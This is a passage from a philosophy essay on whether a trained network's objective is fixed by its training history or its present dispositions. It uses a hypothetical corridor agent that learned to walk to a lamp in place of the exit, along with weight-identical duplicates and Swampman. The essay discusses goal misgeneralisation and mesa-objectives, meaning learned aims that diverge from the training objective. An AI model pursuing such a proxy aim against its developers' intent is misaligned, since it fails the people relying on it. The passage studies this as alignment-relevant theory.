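Critics object that causal-role theories count too many effects as functions. Cummins himself raises this problem against earlier theories. A beating heart keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet, and an appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis, but these are hardly functions. Bigelow and Pargetter make a similar objection to theories like his, on which functions depend on the effects that interest us. If enough people care about rainbows, they argue, such a theory has no good explanation of why making rainbows isn't the function of mist.

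For instance, the brightness group contributes to the network's capacity to warm a room. Cummins answers later in his paper that an analysis is interesting only if it explains a sophisticated capacity through simpler and different ones, organised in a fairly complex way. Heating fails that standard, because every group of neurons warms the chip in much the same way and the heat adds up. Missing the exit is harder to rule out, because the corridor agent reliably misses it whenever the lamp hangs elsewhere, and the same organised parts explain why. The test of changing the surroundings helps here. The agent stops missing the exit when the lamp is moved back over it, so missing exits is not an outcome that the behaviour keeps reaching.

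Malfunction is harder to explain on this view. Once the faulty disk has damaged the brightness group, the group can no longer locate anything. Cummins's definition requires a present ability, so the group no longer has the function of locating things and cannot be failing to perform it. *Functional analysis and the species design* (Neander, 2017) argues that explanations of how bodies and brains work use a notion of normal, proper function that differs from the one Cummins originally defined.

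A dispositionalist could compare the damaged network with a saved copy of its earlier weights. The comparison would show that the network had lost an ability, without any mention of training, but it wouldn't show that the earlier state was the correct one. If an engineer edited the weights so that the figure ignored lamps and always found the exit, most people would call the edit a repair, but the comparison would still show a lost ability.

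### Propensities and nearby possibilities

Bigelow and Pargetter try to keep a standard of success without appealing to the past. On their theory, a trait has a function when it gives its owner a propensity that improves the chances of survival in its natural habitat. A propensity is a kind of disposition, like fragility, that a thing can have without ever showing it. Most bees never use their stings, but the sting still has a function. The theory also implies that a useful trait has a function from its first appearance, before selection has had time to favour it.

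One difficult case is the sound of the heartbeat, which now helps people survive because doctors have used it for diagnosis. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that it seems wrong to call this the sound's function. They suggest that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped anyone.

A network doesn't survive or reproduce, so the theory needs a substitute. For artefacts, Bigelow and Pargetter favour a propensity for selection, based on what people want when they select. Suppose the engineers are now choosing which networks to keep, and they want figures to reach exits. In corridors where a lamp marks the exit, the brightness group makes the corridor agent more likely to be kept, so its function there is to find exits. In corridors where the lamp hangs elsewhere, the group makes the engineers likely to discard the network, so it has no function.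 The group's function isn't to reach the lamp on either reading, even though the theory is purely forward-looking. Which reading applies depends on the agent's natural habitat. Bigelow and Pargetter say that after a sudden change, people at first go by the old habitat and later by the new one, with no sharp point where they switch.

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, also ties function to fitness, but he defines it through possible worlds, or ways things could have gone. A trait has the function of doing F if, in some fairly close possible worlds, it does F and this contributes to the organism's fitness, and those worlds are closer to the actual world than any in which it does F and this does not contribute. Nanay leaves the actual world out of the comparison. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because in close worlds it pumps and this helps. Swampman's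 heart has the same function for the same reason. Wiggling your ears would help if it killed every approaching predator, but the worlds where that happens are too remote to count.

Nanay rejects the etiological account mainly because he thinks it is circular. The account says that your heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, so it needs a way to tell which things are hearts. A misshapen heart that has never pumped would naturally count as one because its function is to pump, but its function is what the account was supposed to explain. The problem is milder for networks because every weight has a fixed place in the architecture, so it is clear which number before an update became which number after it. The circularity returns if one wants to follow "the brightness group" through training and the only thing its members have in common is what they do.

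When Nanay applies his theory to the mind, he limits it to the simple representations that guide actions, such as those of a cup's position and weight when you reach for it. His account of function is more general, so one can apply it to the corridor agent without first deciding what the agent represents. But something has to replace fitness. If reward does, then steering the figure to the exit would always help, while steering it to the lamp would help only where the lamp marks the exit. The group's function would be to find exits, and it would be malfunctioning in the new corridor, as the etiologist also concludes. Anyone who chooses reward has also consulted the training objective to do so.

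A biologist can use survival to decide which effects count towards a trait's function. A network has no obvious equivalent, and using "reaching lamps" instead would assume an answer to the question of what its objective is. An earlier paper, *A Modal Theory of Function*, accepts that functions vary with what is being explained. For example, the eyelid's function is to keep the eye moist when someone is explaining how the eye stays moist. On this view, finding lamps and finding exits could each be the corridor agent's objective, depending on which of its effects someone is trying to explain.

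### Which conditions count

A sugar cube wrapped in cling film wouldn't dissolve if you dropped it into water. We still call it soluble, because it would dissolve under standard conditions. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) uses this point against theories of representation that don't appeal to history. He argues that they all rely on dispositions of parts of the brain, and that whether such a disposition shows itself depends on the rest of the body and the surroundings.

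If the actual body and surroundings count, representations are gained and lost too easily. An animal in a sheltered breeding programme may be unable to do anything that would affect its fitness. On Nanay's theory, it would then have no representations to guide its actions and so would be unable to act, although it plainly does. If only standard conditions count, the theory needs an account of which conditions are standard. Hundertmark thinks the plausible answer is a body and environment in which everything works as designed, and that "design" in biology refers to past selection. On that answer, the theory depends on selection history again and faces the Swampman objection again.

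Hundertmark does not discuss objectives, but a version of the dilemma applies to them. The corridor agent cannot reach any lamp when the lights are off, or when a software fault disconnects the network from the figure's legs. It would be odd to say that its objective disappears when the lights go off and returns when they come back on. A natural reply is that the agent reaches lamps under normal conditions, but if "normal" means "as in training", the account is no longer ahistorical. Training conditions wouldn't single out the lamp as the objective anyway, because the lamp and the exit were always together in training.

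He considers some replies. Defenders could accept that representations are this fragile, which he finds the least promising reply. They could look for standard conditions that don't depend on history, but he says they have yet to give an account of them. Or they could define functions by what things of a type do, which again raises Nanay's question of what makes something a member of the type.

The second reply seems to work better for networks than for animals. The weights determine an output for every possible input, and that whole pattern stays the same when the lights go out. Only the connection between outputs and places in the corridor changes. Engineers can also list the conditions they have in mind, such as lit corridors with one lamp and a working figure, without referring to the past. But the objective is then relative to that list, and another engineer may write a different list.

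### Versions from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually arrive at the dispositional view by separating a network's own objective from its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call the training objective the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimiser, they call the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. They also define a behavioural objective, which is what a system's behaviour suggests it is optimising for. If the corridor agent plans routes to lamps, reaching lamps is its mesa-objective. If it merely turns towards the brighter side, it has no mesa-objective, though its behavioural objective might be the same. Both kinds of objective are facts about the present network, but the lamp test can establish only the behavioural objective, and finding a mesa-objective requires examining the network's internals.

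Alexander Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this gives no reason to expect a trained network to seek reward. In the corridor, the training procedure receives the reward of 1 and then changes the weights. A network could still come to pursue reward, but that would be something to discover about its weights. This is a good objection to inferring a network's goal from its reward function. It is a weaker objection to the etiologist, who claims that training selected the agent for reaching exits, not that the agent wants the reward of 1. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly argues that a language model's training objective constrains the resulting system but does not describe it.

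A long-standing theory of desire in the philosophy of mind applies to aims directly, rather than by way of representation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This version allows for failures caused by false beliefs. If an agent walks towards a lamp's reflection in a mirror, one can say that it wants to reach the lamp and is wrong about where the lamp is. The account has more trouble explaining failures caused by a broken part.

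Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the dispositional theory to language agents, programs that use a language model to record observations and make plans. In one experiment such agents lived in a simulated town, and the developers wrote into one agent's description that it aimed to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked each one what activities to include. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on the dispositional theory, the agent wanted to hold the party. The example poses a difficulty for the view that training fixes objectives, since the aim came from a few lines of text that the developers supplied after training. An etiologist would probably say that training selected the language model for carrying out whatever its instructions describe, and that the party counts as an objective because of that more general function.

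Other researchers have tried to turn the dispositional idea into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, predicts what a system does. They compare the system with an imagined chooser that favours valuable outcomes to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice among $n$ options, one can write the score as

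$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta U(s,a)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $s$ the situation, $a$ the option it takes and $U$ the utility function. The imagined chooser, $\pi_\beta$, picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and picks the most valuable option more reliably as $\beta$ grows. The score measures how much better the best such chooser predicts the behaviour than random guessing does. For a series of choices, the terms add up.

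Suppose that every corridor has one junction with two passages, and that separate coin tosses decide which passage holds the lamp and which holds the exit. The corridor agent takes the lamp's passage 90 times in 100. Let the utility be 1 for the lamp and 0 otherwise. The best imagined chooser then also takes the lamp's passage with probability 0.9, and with logarithms to base 2 the score is

$$0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.76-0.23=0.53$$

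out of a possible 1. Now let the utility be 1 for the exit instead. Because the coin tosses are independent, the agent takes the exit's passage only half the time. No chooser that cares about exits predicts this better than a random guess, so the score is 0.

In the training corridors, where the lamp and the exit always share a passage, both utilities score 0.53. The result depends on which corridors one includes, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the situations can change the score. Anyone who uses their measure must therefore answer Hundertmark's question about conditions explicitly. Two networks with the same weights get the same score on the same corridors, whatever their histories.

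Later work applies the same approach to language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured what each model could do on parts of a task, then checked how fully it used those abilities when given the whole task as its goal. Most models did not use them fully. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to their answers. Larger models chose more consistently. But the answers show only how a model is disposed to answer, and it might act differently when carrying out a task.

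*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. This definition requires more than a good prediction. If somebody swapped the corridor agent's controls so that the output for "left" moved the figure right, a network with fixed weights might go on giving the old outputs and walk away from the lamp. If the engineers retrained it with the swapped controls, it would learn to compensate. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for a thermostat. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. They conclude that a reinforcement-learning policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent by their definition, while the system that includes its training process is.

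Training therefore matters again, though not necessarily as history. On one reading, the test is whether the network would adapt if engineers trained it again from now on. This depends on the dispositions of a larger system, the network together with its training program, and the result would be the same for an untrained duplicate connected to the same program. On another reading, as in the example of the thermostat's designers, the test is whether the weights would have been different had the controls been different from the start. The corridor agent passes, because training would have produced other weights. A duplicate whose weights came together by chance does not, so on this reading the definition does depend on how the weights arose. The choice between these readings doesn't matter for systems that adapt without any change to their weights. A language model that sees in its context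 that "left" now moves the figure right may start answering "right", and it then passes the test on its present dispositions alone.

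## Views that give both history and present structure a part

A theory of objectives can draw on both what training selected a network for and what the network now does. Some accounts require both, and others give each a different role. Nearly all of them began as accounts of function or representation, so applying them to what a system aims at extends them beyond their original subject.

### Task functions

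Williams took from Nicholas Shea the idea that a process can stabilise a disposition because of its outcomes. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines that idea with a condition on what the system can do. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
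- Either a stabilising process explains why the system produces the outcome, or somebody intentionally designed the system to produce it.

Shea's stabilising processes are natural selection, learning from feedback and, for organisms only, contributing to the individual's own survival. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder is an example of robustness, because it crawls along a thin branch, recovers its balance in the wind, gets past the collar on the pole and still reaches the nuts. A ball that shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea doesn't count this as robust, because the ball shakes in the same way whatever its surroundings.

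By the end of training, the corridor agent robustly reaches the exit across training corridors with many different arrangements of turnings. Learning from feedback explains why, since the reward came when the figure was at the exit. Reaching the exit meets both conditions. Reaching the lamp is even more robust, because the agent still reaches the lamp when it hangs elsewhere, but it is less plausibly what training stabilised. Shea holds that stabilisation picks out only the few steps in a chain of effects that contribute to it directly. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving the arm and getting the grape both help explain why the habit lasts, but only getting the grape does so directly. In the corridor, the reward program checked whether the figure was at the exit and ignored lamps.

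The agent no longer reaches the exit reliably in the new corridors. If an outcome had to be robust there too, the agent would have no task function, because reaching the exit would not be robust and reaching the lamp would not have been stabilised. Shea avoids this result by requiring the two conditions to hold together at the time of stabilisation, so a system can keep a task function that it can no longer perform. His example is a guided missile that misrepresents its own location and so reliably arrives a kilometre north of its target. On this reading, the agent's task is still to reach the exit, as the etiologist also says.

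In other cases, the robustness condition rules out a task function. Suppose engineers train a network in only one corridor, and it learns to turn left, left and right whatever the camera shows. Training selected it for reaching the exit, but on Shea's account that isn't its task function, because the network doesn't respond to different inputs. In the case of the mistyped fountain, the engineer designed the network to reach exits, but it never did so robustly, so its only task function is reaching the fountain.

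Shea requires both conditions because a system's internal workings explain how it keeps achieving an outcome, and its history explains why it has workings suited to that outcome. He also argues against Bigelow and Pargetter's proposal to replace past benefits with likely future ones. Almost any outcome would help a system in some circumstances, he says, just as lucky accidents save the cartoon character Mr Magoo from his blunders. A future benefit also can't help to cause what the system does now.

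This account is part of Shea's theory of what internal states represent, and he doesn't offer it as an analysis of biological function or of aims. But it is closer to a theory of objectives than most theories of representation are, because task functions are outcomes that a whole system brings about.

### What a system without a past can acquire

Shea imagines two machines that form by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. Then a random change inside Catcher makes it behave like Misser. If success were whatever a system robustly does, the altered Catcher would be succeeding at missing rather than failing to catch. Shea concludes that neither machine has successes or failures when it first forms.

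He doesn't think this lasts. In another example, an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together a machine that moves along a bench and always stops at one spot. Stopping there is robust but is not yet a task function. Suppose the machine recharges from a power source at that spot. Its visits then help explain why it is still running, and if a fault later made it stop somewhere else, that would be a failure. Systems like this acquire functions one at a time, beginning soon after they start to interact with their surroundings.

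The example fits awkwardly with Shea's own definition, which counts survival only for organisms. He also describes a version that avoids the problem, in which the machine learns from feedback in a simple way. The setting for its stopping place changes at random until it happens to recharge, and recharging then fixes the setting.

An untrained duplicate of the corridor agent is not an organism either, so it would need to learn before it had a task function. If its weights stay fixed, it could walk to lamps for years without acquiring one. If engineers let the reward program update its weights, it can begin to acquire one, and which one depends on the corridors. The updates would strengthen its habit of walking to lamps if the lamps are over the exits, and would tend to weaken that habit if they are elsewhere. Shea also mentions that people can co-opt a system for a function, which takes some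 history too, though perhaps very little.

A trained network is in a much easier position because it has already learned from feedback. Landau and Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that, on Shea's account, a large language model's lack of an evolutionary past need not be a decisive obstacle.

Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and he allows that a human Swampman might have contentful thoughts from the moment of its creation. His verdict on newly formed systems covers simpler processes, such as those that guide a hand to a target. If a network's objective is more like a desire than like a signal in such a process, his theory leaves open whether a duplicate of the network would have an objective immediately.

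### Demski's two kinds of optimisation

In the online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski holds that the meaning of something is what it has been optimised to reflect, and he distinguishes two senses of "has been optimised". A thing is "historically-optimized" if some past process optimised it. It is "structurally-optimized" if assuming that it serves a purpose is a good way to predict what it is like, whatever its past. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense. One can predict a great deal about his body by assuming that its parts serve ordinary biological purposes well.

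Demski grants that the historical and structural readings each have a cost. If history is what counts, Swampman's thoughts are not about anything when he first appears. Demski mostly accepts this, since the case depends on a miracle of physics and doesn't seem to him important for AI safety. He adds, much as Shea does, that Swampman's brain would soon start optimising his thoughts to fit his surroundings. The historical reading, unlike the structural one, also faces a threat of regress. Gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people, so one may feel pressed to find an original source of purpose.

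A drawback of the structural reading is that it gives meaning to chance patterns. Somewhere in the universe, at some moment, drifting dust or gas will form "1+1=2", and on this reading the pattern means something. Demski accepts that a hypothesis about meaningful messages predicts the behaviour of gas in general very badly, which might count against this result, but he answers that it predicts that patch at that moment very well. He thinks we need to be able to consider things individually, though he is less sure of this in a footnote. He treats the choice between the readings as open and calls his own discussion too loose for firm conclusions.

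The problem for the structural view looks smaller for objectives than for meaning. A controller that tosses a coin at each of ten junctions will take the right passage every time in about one run in a thousand (1 in 1,024), and in that run the hypothesis that it is heading for the exit predicts every turn. But a dispositionalist can also ask what the same controller would do in other conditions, and on another run it would probably get lost. An untrained duplicate would find the lamp again, so a dispositionalist can exclude the coin-tossing controller without excluding the duplicate. This test is less help in deciding what the dust means, because a written sum doesn't do anything.

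The corridor agent's objective is exits on the historical reading and lamps on the structural reading. Demski's distinction therefore mostly restates the disagreement about the agent, though it shows that one can speak of optimisation without siding with the etiologist.

### How content arises and what it consists in

Demski wrote the essay in reply to James Diacoumis, who had objected that nothing ever optimised Swampman's thoughts. Diacoumis argued that describing them as if something had may be useful, but it abandons the claim that a history of optimisation gives thoughts their content. In the comments on *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Diacoumis proposes that systems typically acquire content through optimisation, but that once they have it, the present causal roles of their states constitute it. Similarly, people usually become strong through exercise, but being strong depends on the muscles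 they have now.

Diacoumis holds that a state's content depends on the relation between the mechanism that produces the state and the mechanism that uses it. A frog's visual system produces states that respond to flies, and its motor system uses them to aim its tongue. Swampman has the same arrangement of producers and users as anyone else, so his states have content. The dust has no such producer, so if a passer-by reads the sum, the content is in the reader. Diacoumis thus avoids the drawback that Demski accepts, and he wants facts about content not to depend on how anyone finds it useful to describe the system.

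Applied to objectives, the proposal would be that networks usually acquire objectives through training, but that their present organisation determines what those objectives are. In the corridor agent, the brightness group produces a signal that other neurons use to steer towards the lamp, so reaching the lamp would be the objective of both the agent and its untrained duplicate. The training record would be evidence about the agent's objective and would explain how it arose, but would not be part of what makes it the objective.

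Diacoumis acknowledges that several mechanisms may use the same state and that, without selection history, his theory needs another way to choose between them. Selection history singles out the mechanism whose success explains why the state is there. Another commenter observes that philosophers have found it hard to say, from structure alone, what a thing is supposed to do even when it fails to do it. The proposal doesn't yet explain why a damaged brightness group is still supposed to find anything.

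One might look for a standard in whatever currently keeps a system as it is. The philosopher Rosa Cao thinks that the concept of representation we want is ahistorical, and proposes a notion of function that depends on certain forces or mechanisms rather than on the history of selection itself. Suppose these include a training process that is still running. If the corridor agent began to miss exits in the training corridors, the next updates would push it back towards them, so a present fact would favour the exit. That fact would disappear once the engineers froze the weights. Shea considers treating stabilisation as a force that holds a system in place, but rejects the idea because a force acts continuously, while a disposition can go unused for long periods.

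### Two questions about function

Pluralists about function think much of this disagreement is unnecessary. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* (1993) argues that the functions Larry Wright described and those Robert Cummins described are both real but belong to different kinds of explanation. Wright's explain why a part is there, while Cummins's explain how a larger system does something complicated. Someone who says that the fatty sheaths around some brain cells have the function of letting signals travel efficiently over long distances could be giving either kind of explanation. The two explanations answer different questions, even if the sheaths' function turns out to be the same in both.

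Philip Kitcher had proposed uniting the two kinds of function through the idea of design, whose source can be human intention or natural selection. Godfrey-Smith replies with a case about fruit flies. Heat speeds up their development and makes them smaller as adults, which seems to be an inevitable result of their metabolism. Small flies dry out more easily. In a Middle Eastern population, the hot areas are humid, so the flies are larger in the dry areas, where being large helps them. Around Puerto Rico, the hot areas are dry, so the flies are smaller where they need to be large. On Kitcher's view, as Godfrey-Smith understands it, the flies' chemistry would have the function of adjusting size to moisture only in the Middle Eastern population. Godfrey-Smith objects that this treats good luck as if it were an adaptation. The chemistry has a Cummins function in both places because it contributes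 to how the flies respond to their environment, but it isn't there because it helps them in either place.

The two kinds of function can also conflict. Suppose a stretch of DNA was selected for limiting cell division, and a mutation in it produces a tumour. For a researcher studying how the tumour grows, the mutated stretch has a Cummins function in that growth. By Wright's standard, the same contribution is a malfunction. The brightness group is in a similar position in the new corridors. It contributes to the agent's capacity to reach lamps, but it fails to bring the figure to exits, which is the effect that explains its presence. On the pluralist view, both statements are true.

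Godfrey-Smith allows for malfunction even within Cummins's approach. A part malfunctions, relative to an analysis, if it can't do something that other parts of its type do and that the analysis depends on. Engineers often run many copies of one network, so they could compare a copy that has a damaged brightness group with the rest and call it defective. No copy would be defective by this standard for walking to lamps, because they all do it.

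Shaw (2016), in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, surveys several versions of pluralism, including Godfrey-Smith's, and complains that philosophers have said little about what pluralism amounts to or assumes. Still, pluralism is common, at least about representation. Shea doesn't claim that task functions are the only functions that content could depend on. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, write that there may be no single concept of representation that even all of them could accept. They describe three ways of using the word: for any internal state that carries information, for states whose information is useful or in a usable form, and for states that the system actually uses. They think none of these is more correct than the others, because they serve different research projects.

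Landau and Keren are more cautious about moving between such senses. They accept the engineering use of "representation" for a model's internal encodings, but they object when researchers use it to support larger claims. Huh and colleagues found that as models grow, they become more alike in which inputs they encode similarly, and took this as a sign that models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that matching patterns of similarity don't determine what any state represents. They also cite later work in which many of the matches disappeared once researchers corrected for the greater number of chance correlations in larger models.

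Neither paper addresses what networks aim at, and the survey partly assumes an answer. Baker and colleagues discuss people who see a face in an electrical outlet. If all that matters is which objects activate a brain area, the area responds correctly to both faces and things that look like faces. Its response to the outlet is a mistake only if one assumes that its task is something like identifying other people. To apply this to the corridor agent, one would first have to say whether its task is to find exits or lamps.

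### Whether "objective" divides in the same way

One could easily divide the word "objective" and speak of the agent's selected objective, reaching the exit, and its dispositional objective, reaching the lamp. This would prevent a real mistake. Suppose a building manager reads in the training report that the network's objective is to reach exits, and installs it in a building with lamps in the side passages. The statement is true of what training selected for, but the manager has taken it as a prediction of where the network will go.

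The division is incomplete in practice, because people don't always judge networks by their selected objectives or predict them from their dispositional ones. The engineer who typed in the fountain's position will judge the network by whether it reaches exits, which is neither what training selected for nor what the network is disposed to do. An observer who calls an agent mistaken for walking towards a lamp's reflection is judging it by its present aim. Someone who has the training records but can't run the network will predict its behaviour from its history, and will usually be right in corridors like the training ones.

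Shea offers a reason not to separate judgement from prediction completely. He wants to explain why a system succeeds when its internal states are accurate and fails when they are not, and this requires both a standard of success and an account of how the system works. In a reply to critics, he says that the theorist has to work out which behaviours count as successes, and that cognitive scientists are not the authorities on this question. He hypothesises that in many central cases the successes are task functions. A pluralist can accept this as one more legitimate project, as long as it isn't presented as giving the only meaning of "objective".

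Pluralism is least satisfying when people want to know what the network itself wants. A heart can have two kinds of function without any puzzle, because nobody thinks it wants anything. But suppose some networks have desires, and things go well for them when they get what they want. If the corridor agent passes the exit and reaches the lamp, saying that it met one objective and missed another doesn't settle whether it got what it wanted.

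## Identical weights without training: the thought experiment

The corridor agent has both a training history and present dispositions, so anyone who accepts both senses of "objective" can give it one of each. Its untrained duplicate has only the dispositions. Philosophers use Swampman to test historical theories of thought, and the duplicate provides a similar test for historical theories of a network's objective:

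1. The untrained duplicate has the same architecture and weights as the corridor agent.
2. Architecture and weights determine a network's output for every input (or the probability of each output, if the network picks its turns partly at random).
3. The duplicate therefore responds to every input as the corridor agent does, and if it controlled the same figure it would walk to the same places.
4. If objectives supervene on dispositions, two networks can't differ in their objectives without differing in their dispositions, so the duplicate has the corridor agent's objective.
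5. If a network's objective depends on what past selection favoured, the duplicate has no objective, because nothing selected its weights.
6. On the etiological account, then, one of two networks with identical weights has an objective and the other has none.

Both sides can accept all of this. Critics of the etiological account add that a difference that could never affect what either network does can't be a difference in what they aim at, a claim etiologists have to reject.

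The thought experiment needs a duplicate whose weights match the corridor agent's for some reason other than copying. If an engineer copies the agent's file to a second computer, the new file has its weights because the old file had them. That meets Millikan's broad definition of copying, so the new file inherits the function.

### How unlikely the match is

Suppose that the network has 1,000 weights and the computer stores each one in 8 bits. The whole file is then 8,000 bits long. If a fair coin toss sets each bit, the probability of getting exactly the corridor agent's file is

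$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{8000} = 2^{-8000} \approx 10^{-2408}$$

A computer that had drawn a billion billion files every second since the Big Bang would have drawn fewer than $10^{36}$, too few to make a practical difference to those odds. Matching the agent's behaviour is slightly easier than matching its weights, because reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output. Twenty such neurons can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways, which raises the probability to only about $10^{-2390}$.

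The improbability of coin flips producing a duplicate doesn't affect the argument's logic, which concerns what would be true of a duplicate if there were one. Every other file of that length is equally improbable, including whatever useless one the coins actually produce, but a match with a trained network would be a remarkable coincidence.

We may have less reason to trust our reactions to the case because it is so improbable. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, suggests that people credit Swampman with thoughts partly because such a being is so unlikely to appear. Something that looks, walks and quacks like a duck is nearly always a duck, but only because exceptions are so unlikely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander made a similar point about functions. Anything in nature that is so intricately organised as if for a job results from a design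 process, which can be natural selection, so we habitually infer a function when something seems to have one. Anyone who came across a file that steered a figure to lamps would rightly assume that somebody had trained it. In the thought experiment we know that nobody did, but we may still infer an objective out of habit. This weakens any argument that rests on a feeling that the duplicate must have an objective, but not the argument that the same weights cause the same steps.

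Millikan ends her essay by doubting, half in jest, that Swampman is possible. Biologists say that large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when someone throws the ingredients together. One could imagine reversing every motion in the decay of Davidson's body, but then Swampman would run backwards. Light would stream out of his eyes, and he would remember movements he was about to make. A computer file doesn't raise this difficulty, because any string of 8,000 bits is as easy to store as any other, and coin tosses could produce any of them.

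### Three variants

In the first variant, coin tosses set all the weights, which happen to match the corridor agent's. This network's objective is to reach lamps on the dispositional account, but it has no objective on the etiological account. So on the etiological account, the network doesn't fail at anything when the figure it controls passes the exit and stops under a lamp in a side passage, although the trained agent fails by taking the same steps.

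The network could soon acquire an objective. Lalor thinks that historical theories of content have been too restrictive about how quickly a newly formed being can acquire it. He imagines a process that, unlike evolution, selects surroundings to suit a creature. It moves a new Swampman from planet to planet, removing him wherever the air would kill him or he couldn't use the light to see, and leaves him on Earth because his abilities suit it, so there is a causal reason why he and his surroundings match. Lalor finds this route promising but prefers a more conservative one. He is discussing content, but the example extends quite easily to objectives. Suppose that engineers try the coin-toss network in one building after another, remove it whenever the figure gets lost, and leave it in the first building where the figure reaches the exit. The weights never change, yet the network is in that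 building because it reaches exits there. By Larry Wright's two clauses, reaching exits has become its function.

In the second variant, another team trains a network from the same random starting weights, in the same corridors and with the same sequence of random choices. The only difference is that this team's reward program checks whether the figure is under the lamp, while the original checked whether it was at the exit. Since a lamp hangs over every exit, each attempt earns the same reward in both runs. The updates are therefore the same, and the two networks are identical throughout training without any luck.

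On the etiological account, training selected the original agent for reaching exits and the other team's agent for reaching lamps. In the new corridor, both agents pass the exit and stop under the lamp, so the original agent fails and the other succeeds. The etiologist can't dismiss either network as an accident, because both went through ordinary training, and can't call the match improbable, because the same start and the same random choices make it certain. The etiologist can reply that the histories differ, since one reward depended on the exit's position and the other on the lamp's, just as photographs of identical twins could match in every detail and still show different people.

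A dispositionalist will say that the two agents have the same objective and that only one team got the network it wanted. This explains the first team's disappointment without supposing any difference between the networks.

This variant also tests Cao's attempt to define functions without history. On her proposal, a network's objective function, the measure that training improves, takes the place of biological fitness, and gradient descent takes the place of selection. Each setting of the weights is a point in a landscape, with better-scoring settings higher up. A system's functions are determined by what systems at nearby local peaks do. The coin-toss network occupies the same point as the trained networks, so it would have functions from the start. But in the training corridors, every setting of the weights earns the same reward under both teams' programs, so the two landscapes have the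 same shape, and that shape can't determine whether the function is to reach exits or lamps.

In the third variant, training runs normally until the last update, when a fault replaces the update with random noise that happens to make the same changes. Suppose the update would have moved each of the network's 1,000 weights up one step, down one step or not at all, and the noise picks among these with equal probability for each weight. The probability of a match is $3^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-477}$.

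An etiologist can reasonably say that this network still has the function of reaching exits. The genuine last update wouldn't have led to any successes before training stopped either, and the earlier updates have their usual history. Ordinary training also involves luck, because the starting weights are random. But suppose that matching noise had replaced the last two updates, or the last thousand, or all of them. For a run of 100,000 updates, this gives a series of networks with identical weights, and the etiologist has to say that the network at one end has the function of reaching exits while the one at the other end has no function.

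The function could fade gradually along the series, much as one species turns into another without a sharp boundary. How much it faded would also depend on which updates the noise replaced. If recent selection counts most, as Peter Godfrey-Smith argued for biological functions, noise at the end of a run would weaken the function more than noise at the start. So the etiological account can probably handle the series, but it has to accept that an objective can fade away while the behaviour stays exactly the same.

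### Accepting that the duplicate has no function

Millikan accepts that nothing in Swampman has a function, and she argues that this is not just a choice about how to use a word. She calls a group a "real kind" if there is a good reason why what we learn about some members tends to hold for the others. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection keeps weeding out harmful changes. Davidson and Swampman also belong to a real kind, in their case because they have the same inner constitution. Someone who examined Swampman could infer that Davidson is tall and speaks French with an accent. But she argues that no real kind contains Swampman and the rest of humanity, except the kind that contains every physical object, because a series of small molecular changes could turn any swamp person into an elephant or the Eiffel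 Tower.

Humans salivate by reflex, so Davidson probably does, and therefore Swampman does too. Millikan grants that this reasoning is sound, but she denies that anything in the world connects Swampman's reflexes with those of humans in general. She concludes that the science of human psychology doesn't apply to him, and adds that nothing counts as thinking unless it has a purpose.

Her argument about kinds concerns thought, but one can also apply it to objectives. Suppose that engineers train a hundred networks from different random starts, always with a lamp over the exit. If the first few walk to a misplaced lamp, the engineers have good reason to expect the same of the others, because they all had the same training. They have no such reason to expect it of networks made by coin tosses. At most 1,000 single-weight changes would turn the duplicate into any other network of its size, including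 those that walk into walls, so studying a few chance-made networks doesn't show how the rest will behave. But one doesn't need to generalise over that class to ask what this particular duplicate aims at. It has the same architecture and weights as the corridor agent, so whatever one learns about the behaviour of either is true of both.

Millikan also argues that present dispositions can't determine what Swampman's thoughts refer to. She distinguishes "narrow" dispositions, which concern only how his body responds to stimulation, from "wide" ones, which concern things in his surroundings, such as his tendency to recognise Davidson's wife. Defining the wide ones requires deciding which situations count. His actual encounters are too few, and some will involve mistakes. Including every possible situation would add cases that fool him, such as meeting the wife in a perfect disguise or seeing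 mechanical rabbits at Disneyland. Millikan sees no principled way to choose which situations count without looking at history.

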